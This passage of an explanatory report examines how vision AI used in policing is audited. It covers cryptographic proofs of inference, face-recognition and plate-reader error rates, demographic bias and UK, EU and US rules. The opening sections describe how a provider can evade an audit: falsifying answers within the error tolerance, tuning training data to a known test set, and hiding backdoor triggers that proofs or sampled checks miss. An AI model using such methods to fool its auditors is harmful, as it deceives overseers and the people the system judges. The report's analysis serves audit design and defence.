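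A provider can still cheat when the set is secret, because the auditor has to allow for the mistakes an honest model makes. Suppose an honest model gets 10 per cent of the pictures wrong and the auditor tolerates 15 per cent. The provider can then falsify 5 per cent of its answers, which is enough to hide a gap of 10 points between two groups of equal size. In tests that included a small convolutional network trained on photographs of celebrities, providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. When the task was to recognise a smile, which models do accurately, the gap they could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor used more pictures. On a harder attribute, providers could still hide some of the gap no matter how many pictures the auditor used.

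Preventing a swap requires cryptography or repeated inspections. With cryptography, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, which shows that the committed model produced the answer and reveals nothing else about the weights. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) extends this to training, so that a provider can also prove it trained the model honestly on a committed data set. But that method reveals the model's design and doesn't protect against poisoned training data.

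Such proofs guarantee less than they seem to. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider who knows the audit data in advance can construct training data to suit them. A model honestly trained on those data scored over 99 per cent in the audit but below 30 per cent on fresh examples of the same kind, even though all the cryptography worked as intended. Of the nine published schemes it examined, six were at least partly vulnerable. The solution is to make the provider commit to its model before new test data are drawn, so an auditor can't safely reuse an old test set.

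The other obstacle is computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a full proof takes hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Its method checks only randomly chosen parts of the computation, which cuts the time to milliseconds but gives a statistical guarantee instead of a full proof. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors and found that none offered proofs of this kind. Most convolutional networks are far smaller than these models, so proofs for them should be faster, but even one second per image would be too slow for a camera network that handles ten million images a day.

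A provider could instead prove a random sample of its answers, provided it commits to all of them before learning which ones the auditor will check. By the same 3/n arithmetic, 300 checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing a swapped model that changes 1 per cent of the answers. Sampling would usually miss rare triggers. If the auditor checks one image in a thousand and a trigger appears in ten of the ten million images each day, the auditor has about a 1 per cent chance of catching it on any given day. Proving every answer would expose a backdoor added after the audit, but the proofs would all be valid if the backdoor was already in the audited model.

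## Vision systems in public places

A provider can prove that it still runs the audited model, but the pictures the model receives will differ from those in the audit. Street cameras work in rain and at dusk, some are old or badly placed, and the people they film haven't volunteered and may be looking down at a phone. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024 with live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist of wanted or missing people. Very few passers-by are on the list, so even a low error rate can produce more wrong alerts than right ones.

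### Fog, blur and sunny test days

Bad weather weakens the signals that a network's first layer responds to. The vertical-edge filter from the first worked example gave a response of 570 where brightness jumped from 10 to 200. Fog mixes each pixel value x with the brightness A of the fog itself:

$$x'=t\,x+(1-t)\,A$$

Here t is the share of light that gets through. The term A is the same on both sides of the edge, so it cancels and the response shrinks to 570t. If 30 per cent of the light gets through, the response is 171. Motion blur across nine pixels spreads the jump and lowers the largest response to about 127. Low light also shrinks the jump and makes random noise larger relative to it.

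Fog, snow, blur and sensor noise are not tailored to a network's weights as an attacker's perturbation is, so they have to change a picture a lot to cause many errors. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich measured the effect of such changes with ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test pictures with 15 kinds of simulated corruption, including these four, at five strengths. A standard ResNet-50 labelled about 76 per cent of the clean pictures correctly and about 39 per cent of the corrupted ones. Newer networks do much better on this test, but because the corruptions are simulated, the scores are only a rough guide to performance on a real street.

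*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, provides some of the best recent field data. In 2022, 401 actors, extras and police cadets walked repeatedly through the crowds at five police deployments, and the laboratory later ran Corsight's software on the saved video. With a match threshold of 55, the software recognised people on the watchlist on 89 per cent of their walks. The rate was 93 per cent on one day at Piccadilly Circus and 84 per cent on another in Oxford Street. This difference was slightly larger than the difference between demographic groups.

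All five days were bright and sunny, so bad weather does not explain the nine-point range. The test also provides no evidence about performance in rain or low light.

A test in Essex gave a much lower figure. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past the force's cameras, which also used Corsight software. At the same threshold of 55, the system identified only 50.7 per cent of those on the list, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Different cameras, streets or software versions could each explain part of the gap. The National Physical Laboratory had also told its volunteers not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera. POST puts the increase in errors outside test conditions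 at up to 9.3 per cent, which looks low beside a gap of 38 points. Police forces therefore need to test their own cameras to find out how many people they miss.

### Which version did anyone test?

Test results can also fail to match the software in use, either because the software changed after the test or because the good results belong to a newer version. The second problem affected the Police National Database, which British forces use to search for a suspect's face among custody photographs. The database used version 5.5 of Cognitec's matching software, released in 2020. By late 2025 the current version was 5.9, and NIST had recorded improvements in the meantime, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The newest NIST scores therefore didn't apply to the version the police were using.

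Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the force paused its cameras after receiving the Cambridge test results. The supplier then changed the algorithm to reduce differences between groups and began work on further changes. An update that narrows one gap could also alter the rate of false alerts, and only a repeat test would show whether it had.

The force's equality assessment of February 2026 lists outside test results from NIST, dated July 2022, which the supplier had provided during procurement. The results were two years old when regular deployments began in August 2024. The campaign group Big Brother Watch accuses the force of taking the company's claims at face value and using a system it "had not even tested".

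The National Physical Laboratory has tested several companies' products on material from the same 2022 collection, which makes the products easier to compare. However, the material becomes older each year, and a supplier who obtained the images could tune its software to them, though there is no sign that any supplier has.

### Nine true alerts and a hundred false ones

Suppose a camera network scans one million faces, ten of which belong to wanted people. It detects 90 per cent of the wanted people and wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the others. That gives 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so an alert is right only about 8 per cent of the time. In general, the share of alerts that are right is

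$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

where π is the share of passers-by who are on the list, d is the detection rate and f is the false-match rate. Perfect detection would add just one true alert in the example. Cutting the false-match rate to a tenth would remove 90 false ones.

The system in the example is wrong about only 0.01 per cent of the faces it scans, but 92 per cent of its alerts are false. Both figures are correct, so a supplier could cite the first and a critic the second. In 2019, University of Essex researchers found that only 8 of 42 matches were correct across six London police trials (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*).

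False matches also increase with the length of the watchlist, because the software compares each face with every entry. As long as the false-match rate is small, ten times as many entries give about ten times as many false alerts. The table applies several measured rates to the same million faces and ten wanted people.

| Source of the false-match rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
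|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Corsight test, 18,000 on the list, 1 in 5,700 | 9 | 175 | 5% |
| Corsight test, 1,800 on the list, 1 in 57,000 | 9 | 18 | 34% |
| London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25, 3 in a million | 9 | 3 | 75% |

The real London figures were better still. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, or 99.5 per cent. Ten false alerts at a rate of three in a million imply about 3.3 million scanned faces, so there were more than 600 true alerts per million faces instead of nine. The police probably put their cameras where they expect people on the list to pass. Even with the worked example's false-match rate, about 86 per cent of alerts would be correct if there were 600 true alerts per million faces. The usual base-rate warning is arithmetically correct, but it applies to a camera that scans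 everyone to find a handful of people.

A face recognition trial by London's rail police cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). It produced only one false match, but no arrests came directly from face recognition.

Since Essex Police resumed live facial recognition in April 2026, its cameras have scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to a company announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. By the 3/n rule, this puts the false-match rate below about one in 118,000. At the laboratory's estimated rate for a watchlist of 1,800 people, there would be about six false alerts, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.2 per cent. The difference may be because the force uses a shorter list or because the updated software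 is better. The laboratory's estimate is also imprecise, because it was scaled down from results with a list of 180,000, where just three volunteers triggered false alerts.

Deployment records like these don't show how many people the system missed. To measure misses, a tester has to send known people through the crowd, as the National Physical Laboratory and the Cambridge researchers did.

### Plate readers and wrongful stops

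Number-plate cameras scan far more people than police face recognition does. The United States has more than 130,000 AI-powered plate readers from all manufacturers, according to the advocacy group DeFlock, cited in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026). Flock Safety, whose camera the noRecognition team drove past, says more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology. Its cameras record a vehicle's plate, make, model and colour, and alert the police when the plate matches one on a hotlist of stolen or wanted vehicles.

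Flock claims 99 per cent accuracy on 20 billion vehicles a month. In *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras*, Hughes (2026) calculates that this amounts to 200 million mistakes a month. The multiplication is right, but most of these mistakes would have no consequences, because a misread plate triggers an alert only if the wrong number is on the hotlist.

Even if few misreadings trigger alerts, false alerts can outnumber true ones. Suppose the cameras misread 1 per cent of a million plates, and one misreading in a thousand matches a hotlist entry. If 100 of the million vehicles are on the hotlist, the cameras produce ten false alerts and 99 true ones, so about 9 per cent of alerts are false. If only four are on it, 71 per cent are false. Anderson reports that a police department in California found the same share of misread plates among its Flock alerts in 2024.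 The inputs are invented, but the example shows that the company's 99 per cent and the department's 71 per cent could both be true.

Some wrong alerts have led to frightening stops. In July 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, detained a motoring journalist over a supposedly stolen Range Rover. According to Kalmowitz's *A Flock Camera Error Ended With An Auto Journalist Detained By Police* (2026), the police told the couple in the car that officers in Minneapolis "definitely would've come at you with guns drawn". Focal News' *Flock Camera Alerts Lead to Armed Stops of Innocent Drivers, Records Show* describes cases in Wisconsin, Arkansas and Virginia where officers did draw their guns.

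Mistaken police stops involving plate readers often have causes other than a camera error. *Enduring Indignity* (Unruh, 2026) lists eight cases collected by the Institute for Justice, a US legal group. Only one clearly involves a camera misreading a digit. In three, officers had put the wrong plate on a hotlist, and in three others they drew the wrong conclusion from what the camera had recorded. In the last, the system's data linked a suspect's vehicle to his innocent father. The cases were selected, so they can't show how common each fault is. But a perfect plate reader would have prevented only one of the eight stops for certain, and an audit of the network alone would have missed most of the causes.

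Accounts of the same case can also differ on whether the camera or the police made the mistake. In September 2026, a young woman told a US Senate subcommittee about being linked to a fatal hit-and-run. Slashdot's *Flock Blamed for Wrongful 13-Day Imprisonment and a Police Stalking Incident* (2026) carries a report that a Flock camera misidentified her car. The Institute for Justice lists what appears to be the same case, in which a driver was jailed for 13 days after a deadly crash, but blames officers for mistaking one car for another.

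Flock says its alerts are only investigative leads, which leaves the police to check them. This is reasonable, since an officer can compare the photograph with the alert in seconds. However, Focal News reports that body-camera footage shows officers treating alerts as sufficient grounds for a stop and sometimes ignoring evidence in front of them. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Anderson that cities control how long they store the data and who sees it. In August the company shortened its recommended storage time and began cutting off officers who appear to misuse the system.

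DeFlock counts at least 100 cities that have switched off their cameras or ended contracts with Flock or similar companies. Accuracy is one reason, and misuse is another. Officers have used the cameras to stalk former partners, and a Texas sheriff's office used them to track a woman who may have had an abortion. Better image recognition would make that kind of misuse easier.

### Face recognition by demographic group

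The clearest evidence of unequal errors concerns the old software in the Police National Database. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers searched for volunteers' faces among about 180,000 photographs. When the right person was in the database, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The unequal errors appeared when the person wasn't in the database and the software should have returned nobody. The table shows how often it returned someone anyway.

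| Match threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate for Black people was more than a hundred times the rate for white people. There is no reasonable doubt that the rate was higher for Black people, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the standard error of the rate for white people is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if a single volunteer had produced every false match. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would have cut the false-match rate for Black women from 9.9 to 1.2 per cent while lowering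 the correct-match rate by 1.6 percentage points. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 98 per cent of Asian people, 91 per cent of white people and 87 per cent of Black people.

A false match puts at risk the person whose custody photograph the software returns. The test database held about 30,000 photographs for each combination of three ethnic groups and two sexes. A real custody database contains far more white men, which gives the software more chances to confuse one white man with another, so the gap between groups may be narrower in practice than in the test. The real database holds more than 19 million photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. That is about a hundred times as many as the test database, so false matches should be much more common at any given threshold. The volunteers'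 photographs were mostly clear and well framed, unlike much security-camera footage.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report that forces then successfully argued against a more accurate setting because it produced fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, heard about the bias only in late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO calls this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. A regulator that has to rely on what the police choose to disclose can easily miss a problem the police already know about.

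The government plans to replace the software with an algorithm that the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025), which reports the test, makes the weaker claim that there are settings at which accuracy is high and doesn't vary significantly between groups. The police could still choose other settings.

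In the Corsight test, at a threshold of 55, the software recognised Black men on 94 per cent of walks and white men on 86 per cent. The laboratory judged the differences in detection statistically insignificant, but its sample contained only 51 Black men and 86 white men, so the test could have missed a real difference. The Cambridge study did find that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants. Because both studies found a difference in the same direction, chance is a less likely explanation. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, told Computer Weekly that an offender passing the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified "if you're black".

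The Corsight sample was too small to show much about false alerts. Only three volunteers set one off, even with a list of 180,000 people. One was an Asian man and two were Black. If false alerts were equally likely for everyone, three people picked at random from the volunteers would all be non-white about one time in five, so the result is consistent with either an unbiased system or a badly biased one. At a threshold of 50, lower than the 55 Essex Police chose, there were enough false alerts to reveal significant differences, and the laboratory no longer considered the software equitable with a list of 18,000.

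NIST's continuing tests cover many more algorithms. According to Policing Insight, the 16 leading algorithms miss fewer than 1 per cent of matches when testers hold false positives at 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a million passers-by would set off 3,000 false alerts, although NIST searches collections of faces much larger than a police watchlist. Averages can also hide large gaps between demographic groups. NIST's 2019 study found that false-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the algorithm.

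British inspectors found that some police investigators didn't know that a match from a database search is a lead rather than evidence, and that some users submitted blurred photographs or pictures containing several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the data protection regulator audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. POST links the database technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

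### Duties to test, and access for testers

No British statute deals specifically with police use of face recognition. The most relevant duty to test the software comes from equality law, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and ages. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it hadn't done enough to find out whether its software was biased. Computer Weekly reported that Essex Police cited the same duty when it commissioned its two tests.

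In November 2026 the Home Office announced a law that would require rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a police force that breaks the rules. The law has not yet taken effect, and a system could meet the testing requirement as announced without anyone checking how it responds to a printed pattern or a planted trigger.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include most face recognition at a distance, to withstand errors and faults in their surroundings. It also requires measures, "where appropriate", against attacks that use data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components or adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify a perturbation size or a minimum robust accuracy, so its practical force will depend on technical standards. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but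 the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for these systems. Plate readers don't identify people by their bodies, so the rules for biometric systems probably don't cover them.

The Act also allows deeper access than British testers have needed so far. Companies that follow the official standards can assess their own biometric systems. An outside body doing the assessment can demand the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which should cover some of the updates that make an audit out of date.

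In the United States, no general federal statute requires independent tests of police face recognition or plate readers. Under White House guidance from April 2025, federal agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, but the guidance doesn't bind the city and county forces that buy most plate readers. These forces can compare alerts with the stored photographs, as the California department did. An outsider can usually test a camera only by driving past it, and needs the force's help to learn what the system recorded.

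The British tests needed only black-box access. The National Physical Laboratory submitted images and video and recorded the matches and scores, while the Cambridge researchers watched which actors set off an alert. This access is enough to measure error rates by group, but neither team searched for a backdoor. Police forces and government departments commissioned the tests, and members of the public have no comparable way to run one.

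### Accidents and deliberate manipulation

Every wrongful stop and arrest described here began with an accidental error, such as a misread digit, a poor match, a wrong hotlist entry or an officer's mistake. None involved an adversarial pattern. The noRecognition test, a public demonstration, was the only deliberate attempt to fool a network among these deployments, and its pattern alone didn't reliably hide the car. There seems to be no documented case of a criminal using a printed adversarial pattern to defeat a police camera.

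Simpler forms of deliberate interference are common. People have vandalised Flock cameras in at least 36 US states, according to Anderson's review of local news. They have sawn cameras down, shot at them and covered them in paint. One man in Minnesota regularly blocks a camera with a sign taped to a roof rake. In Britain, people can generally cover their faces near a live face-recognition camera unless the police have invoked a special power against disguises. These methods require no knowledge of the network and still work after a software update.

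The lack of documented attacks is better evidence about attacks that cause false matches than about attacks that hide someone from the system. People who are stopped because of a false match can report it, but successful hiding sets off no alert.
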